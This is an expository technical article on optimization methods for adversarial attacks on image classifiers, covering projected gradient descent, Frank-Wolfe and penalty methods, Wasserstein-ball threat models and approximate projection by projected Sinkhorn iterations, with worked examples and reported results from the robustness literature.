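# Optimizers for adversarial attacks under Wasserstein, perceptual and spatial threat models

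## Searching an allowed set for the worst image

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label. An adversarial attack starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly and searches for an altered version that it labels wrongly. Researchers use these attacks to measure how much alteration a classifier can tolerate, and to produce training images that should help classifiers tolerate more.

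A test of this kind needs a rule about which alterations count, because an attacker who could swap a picture of a dog for a picture of a cat would always win. The threat model sets this rule by fixing an allowed set of altered images for each original image x. In most of the literature the set is an Lp ball. An L∞ ball of radius ε lets every pixel value move by at most ε, while an L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. These balls are easy to search, but they match human judgements of a "small" change rather poorly. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, give the example of a six-pixel image that moves one pixel to the right. Pixel values change by the maximum possible amount, so the shifted image lies far outside any small L∞ ball, though hardly anyone would call the shift large. Other threat models allow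 changes like this one. Some use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much pixel mass moves and how far. Others use a learned measure of visual similarity, or allow rotations and warps directly. These sets are harder to search, which affects what can be concluded from a failed attack.

### The attack as a maximization

Write y for the correct label, f for the classifier and ℓ for its loss, a number that grows as f gives less probability to y. The attacker's problem is then:

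maximize ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here d is the distance, ε the radius and n the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps x′ a valid image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this the inner maximization because it is part of a larger problem, choosing the network's parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, adversarial training does this by running an attack on each training image, then updating the network on the attacked image instead of the original.

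A poor inner search can spoil that update. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a model that has a single parameter θ, a loss of max(θx′, 0)² and an attacker who picks x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, and training on it pushes θ down. But the slope of the loss is zero at x′ = 0, so a search can stall there. If it does, the update to θ is also zero, and training stops while the model is still vulnerable.

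The loss is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal of a wrong label. Suppose there are ten classes. If a classifier gives an image's correct label probability 0.30 and each other label about 0.08, it still classifies the image correctly, at a cross-entropy loss of 1.20. If it gives another image's correct label 0.45 and a single wrong label 0.55, it misclassifies that image, at a loss of only 0.80. Maximizing cross-entropy would therefore select the first image, even though the attack fails. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes part of the overestimation in common attacks to this mismatch. Many attacks therefore maximize the margin, the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, which is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

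Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no image in the allowed set makes the classifier err. The allowed set includes the original image, so an image that the classifier gets wrong before any attack also lowers robust accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), the problem is NP-hard for Lp balls even with single-layer networks. Experiments instead measure accuracy under attack, the share of test images on which a particular attack fails. Papers often call this figure "robust accuracy" too, a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularizing.

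### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), though "ascent" would be the better word because the method climbs the loss here. It starts at the original image or a random point in the allowed set, then repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
2. Take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If one measures step size in L∞, this adds α·sign(g), so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α. In L2 it adds α·g/‖g‖₂.
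3. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, replace it by the nearest point of the set in Euclidean distance. This replacement is the projection.
4. Stop if the classifier now errs, or if the budget of iterations has run out.

A single L∞ step with α = ε, taken from the original image, is the older fast gradient sign method.

For the common balls, projection takes one line. Let δ be the proposed change to x. For the L∞ ball, clip each entry:

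δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

For the L2 ball, shrink the whole change if it is too long:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

The pixel range is easy to handle. In the L∞ case, the radius and the pixel range combine into one interval for each pixel's change, from max(−ε, −xᵢ) to min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, if a step would raise a pixel at 0.98 by 0.05, the interval limits the rise to 0.02, because the pixel reaches white before the change reaches ε. In the L2 case, Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the pixel range and then shrinking the perturbation always gives an allowed image, although not always the nearest one.

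Because projection takes so little compute, an evaluator can run many iterations and restarts. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from L∞ balls on two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and does not rule out isolated maxima that all the restarts missed. Later results on a larger dataset, ImageNet, are consistent with the conjecture. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of the figure from an ensemble of attacks that takes much more compute. Against an undefended network, PGD needed a median of three iterations.

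The same work describes how PGD fails. When the attack does not succeed on an image, the steps move outward, the projection brings them back, and the search often ends up cycling among the same few boundary points. Since the next step depends only on the current point, a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat itself forever. One can safely stop the search there, but the ball may still contain an image that the classifier gets wrong.

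### Projection, linear oracles and penalties

PGD enforces the constraint by leaving the set and coming back. Frank-Wolfe methods never leave it. At the current image xₖ they replace the loss by its linear approximation and look for the point v of the allowed set where that approximation is highest. The routine that does this is a linear minimization oracle, or LMO (the convention is to minimize, so an attacker who wants a high loss feeds it −g). Then the method averages:

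xₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)·xₖ + γₖ·v

The weight γₖ lies between 0 and 1, and 2/(k + 2) is a standard choice. If the set is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its members, the average is also a member. For the L∞ ball, v is x + ε·sign(g), and for the L2 ball, it is x + ε·g/‖g‖₂. For the L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the oracle's output puts the entire allowed change on the one pixel value with the largest gradient.

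Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, recommended Frank-Wolfe because PGD tends to end at the boundary of the ball, while averaging keeps the changes smaller. Smaller changes are no advantage when measuring robust accuracy at a fixed radius, since an image on the boundary counts as much as one inside. A more important advantage is that for some sets, such as those in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020), the oracle takes little compute and projection takes a lot.

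*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares the two approaches on the L1 ball, which is a milder example. With a ResNet-56 network on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 64/255, ten Frank-Wolfe steps lowered accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08%. Ten PGD steps lowered it only to 94.19% and took about a hundred times as long. The direction of the steps may explain the gap in accuracy more than projection does. PGD spread its tiny budget over about 2,950 of the 3,072 pixel values, while Frank-Wolfe changed fewer than three on average. A PGD step matched to the L1 ball would also have concentrated the budget.

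Penalty methods drop the constraint and charge for breaking it. For a fixed radius, the attacker maximizes

ℓ(f(x′), y) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where λ is the price of each unit of excess distance. This needs no projection and no oracle, only a distance with a usable gradient, so it works almost anywhere. The trouble is λ. Too low a price lets the search drift out of the allowed set, and too high a price can make the distance term swamp the loss.

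In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner met the same difficulty in the reverse problem of finding the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Their attack minimizes the distance plus a constant c times a misclassification term. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but values above 1 made the changes larger than necessary, so they ran a binary search over c. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Rony, Granger and colleagues note that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. During the search, their own method raises the weight while the constraint fails and lowers it once the constraint holds. This is also the basic idea of a dual variable, which is a weight attached to a constraint.

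### What goes wrong with the harder sets

The Wasserstein ball is convex, so projection and Frank-Wolfe can both be used on it, but both require a lot of computation. Even computing the distance between two images means solving an optimization problem over transport plans, which are tables that list how much mass goes from each pixel to each other pixel. For a 32 × 32 greyscale image, the table has 1,024² entries, or about a million, and PGD would have to solve a problem of that size at every step. Wong and colleagues judged that exact projection with an off-the-shelf solver would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation. Switching to Frank-Wolfe does not remove this difficulty by itself, because its oracle is a linear program of the same size. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) therefore had to develop a specialized algorithm for it.

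With a learned perceptual distance such as LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on two images, the allowed set is also not guaranteed to be convex, so the average of two allowed images may fall outside it. Frank-Wolfe relies on convexity to stay inside the set, so its steps can now leave it. Projection has no formula either, and the search for the nearest allowed image is itself non-convex and can stop at an image that isn't the nearest. Penalties can still be used, as can general-purpose solvers for constrained problems, which Liang and colleagues adapt for this purpose.

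An attacker who may rotate and shift an image has three numbers to choose, an angle and two offsets. The resulting images form a thin, curved sheet in pixel space, and almost any gradient step on the pixels leaves it. Averaging allowed images doesn't help, since the average of two rotated copies of a digit shows both copies overlaid. The attack therefore searches over the three numbers and applies the rotation and shift to produce each image. It stays within the limits by clipping each number to an interval. Warps work similarly but have far more parameters, such as a small displacement for each pixel.

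### How a weak or careless search distorts the result

If a classifier gets 80 of 100 test images right, but for 50 of those 80 the allowed set contains an image that it gets wrong, its robust accuracy is 30%. An attack that finds such an image in only 20 of the 50 cases leaves 80 − 20 = 60 images counted as robust, so the measured robust accuracy is 60%, twice the true value.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy as long as every attacked image is valid. A successful attack proves that a test image is vulnerable by finding an allowed image that the classifier gets wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such image exists. The gap between the two accuracies is the share of test images whose vulnerability the attack missed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attaches the same caveat even to AutoAttack, the standard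 ensemble for Lp balls, since a stronger attack may be found. Adding attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

A weak search can misrank classifiers because it overstates the robustness of some more than others. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) retested several published defences under L∞ limits with a search that estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes to the pixels, and so does not depend on the network's own gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0% for one ImageNet defence, and from 75% to below 10% for PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues started at 47% and hardly changed, so the stronger search reversed its ranking against PixelDefend.

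All of this happened on L∞ balls, where projection is exact and takes very little computation. On the harder sets, a search can miss the worst image in more ways, and there was less to check it against, at least when Liang and colleagues were writing in 2023. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, covered only L2 and L∞ at the time.

The opposite error comes from counting attacked images that are outside the allowed set. Suppose another attack on the same classifier succeeds on all 50 vulnerable images, but also fools the classifier on 15 of the 30 robust ones by exceeding the radius. The reported robust accuracy is then 80 − 65 = 15%, half the true value. Penalty methods are prone to this error because they do not guarantee that the final image is allowed, and an approximate projection or a badly computed distance can have the same effect. An attack with 20 valid successes and 30 invalid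 ones would give the correct figure of 30%, but only because the two errors cancel. Recomputing the distance and checking the pixel range for every final image, then counting only valid images as successes, restores the upper bound on robust accuracy, though the bound may be very loose.

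## The Wasserstein distance between images and the ball it defines

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the minimum work needed to turn one into the other by moving mass between pixels. Each pixel's value is the mass at its position, and work is the mass moved times the distance it travels, summed over all moves.

### A linear program over transport plans

Let x and z be two images with n pixels each and the same total mass, meaning the same sum of pixel values. A transport plan Π is an n × n table whose entry Πᵢⱼ gives the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. The diagonal entry Πᵢᵢ is the mass that stays at pixel i. A second table, the cost matrix C, lists the price of moving one unit of mass from i to j. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* this price is the straight-line distance between the two pixels, so staying put costs 0, a step to the next pixel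 in the row costs 1 and a diagonal step costs about 1.41. The distance is then:

W(x, z) = minimum over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every pixel i (the row constraints)
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every pixel j (the column constraints)
- Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair

The row constraints require the mass leaving pixel i plus the mass staying there to equal the original image's mass at i. The column constraints require the mass ending up at pixel j to equal the new image's mass at j. The objective and constraints are linear in the entries of Π, so this is a linear program. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) defines a wider family of distances that weight each unit of mass moved by the pixel distance raised to a power p, but its reported results are for p = 1, as here.

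Let x = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) be a row of four pixels, and let z = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) be x shifted one pixel to the right. One way to turn x into z is to move the mass in each of the first two pixels one step, which gives a total mass times distance of 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 1. Another is to leave the second pixel's mass in place and move the first pixel's mass two steps, which gives 0.5·2 = 1. No plan has a smaller total, because the centre of mass has to travel from position 1.5 to position 2.5, and when the total mass is 1, moving an amount m over a distance d shifts the centre by at most m·d. The Wasserstein distance between x and z is therefore 1. By the same argument, shifting any image of total mass 1 by k pixels moves it a Wasserstein distance of k, as long as nothing leaves the frame.

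The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around x contains the images whose Wasserstein distance from x is at most ε. For an image of total mass 1, a radius of 0.1 allows moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten pixels. The ball is convex. If one transport plan turns x into z₁ and another turns x into z₂, each with a transport cost of at most ε, their average turns x into the average of z₁ and z₂. Its cost is the average of the two costs, so it is also at most ε.

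### Cheap shifts and expensive greying

Lp distances don't measure how far anything in an image moved. If a single white dot on a black background moves k pixels, the Wasserstein distance is k, while the L∞ distance is 1 and the L2 distance is √2 for any k ≥ 1.

Slight greying has the opposite effect. In a row of 32 pixels, the width of a CIFAR-10 image, the left half is white and the right half black. Lowering every white pixel to 0.9 and raising every black one to 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of only 0.1, but it moves a tenth of the mass from one half to the other, an average of 16 pixels. With the total mass scaled to 1, the Wasserstein distance is 1.6. Shifting the whole row by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. The Wasserstein distance for greying also grows with the width of the image, because the mass moves further, while the L∞ distance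 stays the same.

Hu and colleagues measured the Wasserstein and L2 distances produced by ordinary distortions, averaged over the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. When they moved MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image width, the Wasserstein distance grew almost in proportion, from 1.0 to 2.2 to 4.2, while the L2 distance only doubled, from 5.2 to 10.3. Increasing the rotation from 5° to 20° tripled the Wasserstein distance, from 0.5 to 1.5, and roughly doubled the L2 distance, from 3.7 to 7.8. Widening the blurring kernel from 3 to 7 pixels raised the Wasserstein distance on MNIST more than proportionally, from 0.3 to 1.6.

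On CIFAR-10, L2 and Wasserstein distance can rank distortions in opposite orders. A 5% translation is further from the original than a 7-pixel blur in L2 (41.0 against 31.3), but less than half as far in Wasserstein distance (1.0 against 2.2). These L2 figures are only useful for comparison with each other, because they cannot refer to pixel values between 0 and 1. On that scale, no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, and the 20% translation scores 82.6.

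### How the papers scale the radius

A bright image has more mass to move than a dark one, so a fixed budget of mass times distance would be stricter for bright images. The papers correct for this in different ways, so the same ε can mean different things from one paper to another.

Wong and colleagues divide each image by its total mass, so that every image has mass 1. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* keeps the original pixel values and scales the budget instead:

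W(x, z) ≤ δ, where δ = ε·Σᵢ xᵢ

For a digit with a total mass of 100, ε = 0.5 gives δ = 50. Dividing both images by 100 brings the budget back to 0.5, so in both papers ε is the average distance that a unit of the image's mass may travel.

For colour images, Hu and colleagues scale the red, green and blue channels to mass 1 separately and add up the three channels' distances. This makes no difference for greyscale images. For a colour image with equal mass in each channel, the result is three times the distance under Wong and colleagues' scaling. Moving everything one pixel to the right, for example, gives a distance of 3 instead of 1. However, the projection algorithm in Hu and colleagues' paper works on a single vector of total mass 1, so it is unclear which scaling was used for the CIFAR-10 accuracies.

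Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues also list ε multiplied by the number of pixels in their tables of accuracy under attack. The multiplication seems to be for presentation only, since their released code, *improved_wasserstein*, uses radii such as 0.005. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a listed radius of 100 means ε ≈ 0.128. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions but 3,072 pixel values, and the paper does not specify which count it uses, so a listed radius of 100 could mean 0.098 or 0.033. Either figure would be about three times smaller if the distances were summed over channels, so the radius on Wong and colleagues' scale could be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.098.

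On MNIST, then, radii from all three papers are comparable once Hu and colleagues' figures are divided by 784. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' radii are directly comparable with those in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, but Hu and colleagues' can be converted to the same scale only to within a factor of nine. Radii also differ a lot between datasets. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* tests 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and 0.001 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, where the largest radius allows half a percent of the mass to move by one pixel.

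### Why mass must be conserved

Dividing both images by their mass is harmless if the masses are equal, but otherwise it hides a difference in brightness. Hu and colleagues noticed that Wong and colleagues' stated threat model constrains only the normalized images, so an attacker can freely dim the picture. For example, dividing (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) by 30 gives roughly (0.017, 0.017, 0, 0), which normalizes back to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the distance between the original and the dimmed image is zero.

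Hu and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. When they divided every test image by 30, the network misclassified 86% of them. The change is easy to see, since white strokes end up at about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is nearly black. But the stated definition allows it at every radius, so under that definition the network's robust accuracy was at most 14% even at radius zero.

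The attack that Wong and colleagues actually ran did not exploit the loophole. It scaled each projected image back to the original's total mass, so it searched a narrower set than the one they had defined. Hu and colleagues made the condition explicit in their corrected ball:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 }

Here ‖x‖₁ is the total mass, the sum of the pixel values. The last condition matters more than it does for an Lp ball. A white pixel already has the maximum value, so it can receive mass only if it gives some up, and the ball around an all-white image contains only that image, whatever the radius. Clipping pixel values after a projection is not enough to keep an image in the ball, because the clipped image may violate the mass condition or exceed the radius.

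Read literally, the corrected definition still has a gap for colour images. It keeps the total mass over all channels constant, but the distance normalizes each channel separately. An attacker could therefore scale the red channel up and the blue channel down so that the total mass stays the same. As long as no red value exceeds 1, the distance stays at zero even though the image has changed colour. Hu and colleagues' algorithm does not do this because it moves mass only within a channel. Requiring each channel to keep its own mass would close the gap in the definition.

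Because Wasserstein transport conserves mass, brightening a whole image by 1% puts it outside the Wasserstein ball at any radius, even though the change is tiny in L∞. Accuracy under a Wasserstein attack therefore does not measure robustness to changes in exposure. An unbalanced transport problem, which penalizes creating or destroying mass, is one way to include these changes.

### Do Wasserstein-trained classifiers resist real shifts and blur?

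The Wasserstein ball is appealing largely because small shifts and rotations lie close to the original image, so training a classifier against Wasserstein attacks might help it handle them better. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers against their own, stronger attack and compared them with standard classifiers on fixed distortions. The table gives each distortion's average Wasserstein distance and both classifiers' accuracy in percent.

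| Distortion | MNIST distance | MNIST standard | MNIST Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Translation, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
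| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Training against Wasserstein attacks mostly didn't help with translation, rotation and blur. On MNIST, the Wasserstein-trained classifier was ahead only at the largest translation, by one point. On CIFAR-10 it did far better on blur, which Hu and colleagues call the only effective case, although it also led by 6.5 points on 20° rotations. The comparison includes no classifier trained against L2 or L∞ attacks, so the gain on blur might come from adversarial training in general rather than the Wasserstein ball.

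Hu and colleagues suggest that training had not produced robustness at a large enough radius, and their MNIST figures support this. A 5% translation moves an image a Wasserstein distance of 1.0 on average. At a radius of about 1.02 (800 in their scaled units), their attack cut the Wasserstein-trained classifier's accuracy to 14%. Its accuracy under an actual 5% translation was 91.2%, but the standard classifier's was 97.8%, so its success on small shifts is not evidence that Wasserstein training helped.

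An earlier experiment, in *Wasserstein Diffusion Tikhonov Regularization* (2019), was more encouraging. It trained networks with a smoothness penalty based on Wasserstein geometry instead of training on attacked images. It then shifted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sideways by increasing amounts and counted how often the predicted label changed. The penalty made predictions more stable. The networks had trained without any data augmentation, so they may have had more room to improve than Hu and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier, which lost only 1.2 points at the largest shift. Counting label changes is also a weaker test than measuring accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same wrong label gets a perfect score.

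The other explanation that Hu and colleagues offer is that the ball contains too much. A radius of 1 covers a one-pixel shift of the whole image, but it also covers moving any quarter of the mass by four pixels in arbitrary directions. Training has to guard against all of these images, and few of them look like a shift. They propose limiting how unevenly the mass moves, by capping the variance of its displacement:

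V(Π) = Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·‖pⱼ − pᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·(pⱼ − pᵢ)‖²

Here pᵢ is the position of pixel i and the total mass is 1. In the four-pixel example, the plan that moves both piles one step has V = 1 − 1 = 0, while the plan that carries one pile over the other has V = 2 − 1 = 1, although both have the same transport cost and produce the same image. A low cap on V would favour coherent motion, but the constraint would not be convex. Moving everything one pixel left or one pixel right has zero variance, but the average of these two plans sends half the mass each way and has a variance of 1. Existing projection methods rely on convexity, so Hu and colleagues left the idea untested. They also warn that restricting transport to a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, a common way to save computation, rules out shifts of more than two pixels.

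## Approximate projection by projected Sinkhorn iterations

Each step of PGD on the Wasserstein ball produces an image w that is often outside the ball around the original image x, so the attacker has to replace w with its projection z. Checking whether a candidate z is in the ball requires a transport plan from x to z, so the search has to cover the image and the plan together. Wong and colleagues made this practical with projected Sinkhorn, an iterative method that solves a slightly different problem. Solving this problem takes much less computation, but it can leave most of the attacker's perturbation budget unused.

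### The exact projection

If x has total mass 1, the exact projection solves:

minimize ½·‖w − z‖² over z and Π

subject to

- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every pixel i
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every pixel j
- Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε
- Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair

The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program. The gradient step may have given w negative values or a total mass other than 1, but the constraints ensure that z is nonnegative and has a total mass of 1.

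The program has n² + n variables. For an MNIST image, with n = 784, these are 614,656 plan entries and 784 pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image needs three plans if mass stays within its colour channel, with 3,145,728 entries in total. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the plans have about 7.5 billion entries, and Wu (2020) estimates in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* that storing them alone takes roughly 28.1 GB.

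### Adding an entropy term

The objective depends on the plan only through z, and many plans lead to the same z. Wong and colleagues add a term that singles out one of them:

minimize ½·‖w − z‖² + γ·Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·log Πᵢⱼ

The constraints stay the same. The sum Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·log Πᵢⱼ is the plan's negative entropy, so it is lowest when the plan spreads mass as evenly as possible. The weight γ sets how much this term matters relative to closeness to w. Wong and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so a large λ in their paper corresponds to a small γ here.

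The new term gives the plan a simple formula. To find it, divide the objective by γ and attach a dual variable to each constraint. The variable αᵢ belongs to the mass leaving pixel i of the source image, βⱼ to the mass arriving at pixel j of the projected image, and ψ ≥ 0 to the transport budget. This gives the Lagrangian:

‖w − z‖²/(2γ) + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·log Πᵢⱼ + Σᵢ αᵢ·(xᵢ − Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ) + Σⱼ βⱼ·(zⱼ − Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ) + ψ·(Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ − ε)

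Setting its derivatives with respect to zⱼ and Πᵢⱼ to zero yields:

zⱼ = wⱼ − γ·βⱼ

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + βⱼ − ψ·Cᵢⱼ − 1)

Each plan entry depends on one number for the pixel that sends the mass, one for the pixel that receives it, and a discount for distance that steepens as ψ rises. Substituting both formulas back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem, which is to maximize

g(α, β, ψ) = Σᵢ αᵢ·xᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ·wⱼ − (γ/2)·Σⱼ βⱼ² − ψ·ε − Σᵢⱼ exp(αᵢ + βⱼ − ψ·Cᵢⱼ − 1)

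over α, β and ψ ≥ 0. The best dual variables give the best image and plan of the regularized problem through the two formulas above. An MNIST projection now has 2n + 1 = 1,569 unknowns instead of about 615,000, and the only inequality left is ψ ≥ 0.

### One pass through the updates

Projected Sinkhorn maximizes g by updating one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed.

1. **The α update.** Setting the derivative of g with respect to αᵢ to zero gives

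   αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βⱼ − ψ·Cᵢⱼ − 1)

This rescales row i of the plan to sum to xᵢ. A black pixel has no mass to move, so αᵢ = −∞ and its row is all zeros.

2. **The β update.** Write sⱼ for Σᵢ exp(αᵢ − ψ·Cᵢⱼ − 1). The condition on βⱼ is then γ·βⱼ + sⱼ·exp(βⱼ) = wⱼ, where βⱼ appears both inside and outside the exponential. The solution uses the Lambert W function, written here as lambert(t), which returns the number u that satisfies u·exp(u) = t:

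   βⱼ = wⱼ/γ − lambert((sⱼ/γ)·exp(wⱼ/γ))

3. **The ψ update.** No closed formula exists for ψ, so the method takes a Newton step, which uses the first and second derivatives of g:

   ψ ← ψ + (Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ²

If the current plan's transport cost exceeds the budget, ψ rises and long moves are penalized more. If the cost is below the budget, ψ falls, though the step may have to be shortened to keep ψ from going below zero.

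4. **Stopping and recovery.** The passes end when g changes by no more than 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴·g. The projected image is then zⱼ = wⱼ − γ·βⱼ.

In Wong and colleagues' main text, the α formula lacks log xᵢ and has the opposite sign. Their pseudocode and Hu and colleagues' derivation both have the form given here.

The name comes from Sinkhorn's algorithm, which computes entropy-regularized transport between two known images by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the plan. In a projection, the second image is unknown, so the column sums are not fixed. The β update instead sets each column sum to a value between its current value and the corresponding value in w.

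The iterations can be followed by hand on a two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5). Let the cost of moving a unit of mass between the pixels be 1, and let ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1. A PGD step gives w = (0.52, 0.48). Starting from β = (0, 0) and ψ = 1, the α update gives a plan that moves about 0.135 units of mass in each direction, at a total cost of 0.269. The β update changes the column sums to about 0.517 and 0.483. The cost is still far above ε, so the Newton step raises ψ to about 1.63. Further passes bring ψ to about 2.21, the cost to 0.1 and the image to about (0.513, 0.487).

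The β update is the awkward step to compute because software evaluates the Lambert function with a root-finding routine, once for every pixel in every pass. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* reports that this function took 26% to 32% of the time for each pass on one GPU, depending on the dataset. The number of passes needed is also hard to predict, and Wu lists the method's exact convergence rate as unknown.

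### Moving mass only within a small window

The dual has few unknowns, but the updates still sum over all pairs of pixels, so a pass takes O(n²) operations. Wong and colleagues reduce this with local transport, which lets mass move only within a k × k window centred on its starting pixel. Each row of the plan then has at most k² nonzero entries, so a pass takes O(nk²) operations, which is linear in the number of pixels for a fixed window size.

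With 5 × 5 windows, an MNIST plan has at most 19,600 entries, about a thirtieth of the full number. For ImageNet, the count drops from 7.5 billion to under 4 million. Local transport also suits a GPU well because the cost Cᵢⱼ depends only on the offset between two pixels. The factors exp(−ψ·Cᵢⱼ) therefore form the same small grid around every pixel, and the sums in the updates become convolutions with that grid.

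A plan restricted to local windows is still a valid transport plan, so any image it produces with a transport cost of at most ε lies in the original Wasserstein ball. The restriction can weaken the attack, though, because it rules out moving even tiny amounts of mass long distances and so shrinks the part of the ball that the attack can search.

### Inside the ball, but not at the nearest point

Once the passes have converged, the regularized plan turns x into z at a transport cost of at most ε. The Wasserstein distance W(x, z) is the minimum transport cost over all plans, so it is also at most ε and z is in the ball. But the optimal plan may have a much lower transport cost than the regularized one. In that case z lies well inside the ball, whereas an exact projection of a point outside the ball always lies on the boundary.

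*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* measures this gap on two random images of 20 × 20 pixels. Each image's pixel values were drawn independently from a uniform distribution, then scaled to sum to 1. The Wasserstein distance between the images was 0.797. The paper uses projected Sinkhorn to project one image onto balls around the other, then computes the exact distance of each result from the centre with a linear programming solver.

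| γ | Distance at ε = 0.5 | Iterations | Distance at ε = 1.0 | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 2·10⁻⁴ | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 5·10⁻⁵ | failed | – | failed | – |
| Correct value | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

At ε = 0.5, the result should lie on the boundary, at distance 0.500. With γ = 10⁻³, its distance is only a little more than half that. Lowering γ tenfold brings it to 0.437 but takes about seven times as many iterations. At ε = 1.0, the second image is already in the ball, so a correct projection would leave it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn instead reduces its distance from 0.797 to between 0.356 and 0.555.

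The test used a single pair of images, and random noise does not resemble a photograph, so the exact distances should not be applied to real data. But the test does rule out local transport as the cause, because all the methods used 5 × 5 windows, and two methods from the same paper that were more accurate reached 0.500 and 0.797 to three decimal places.

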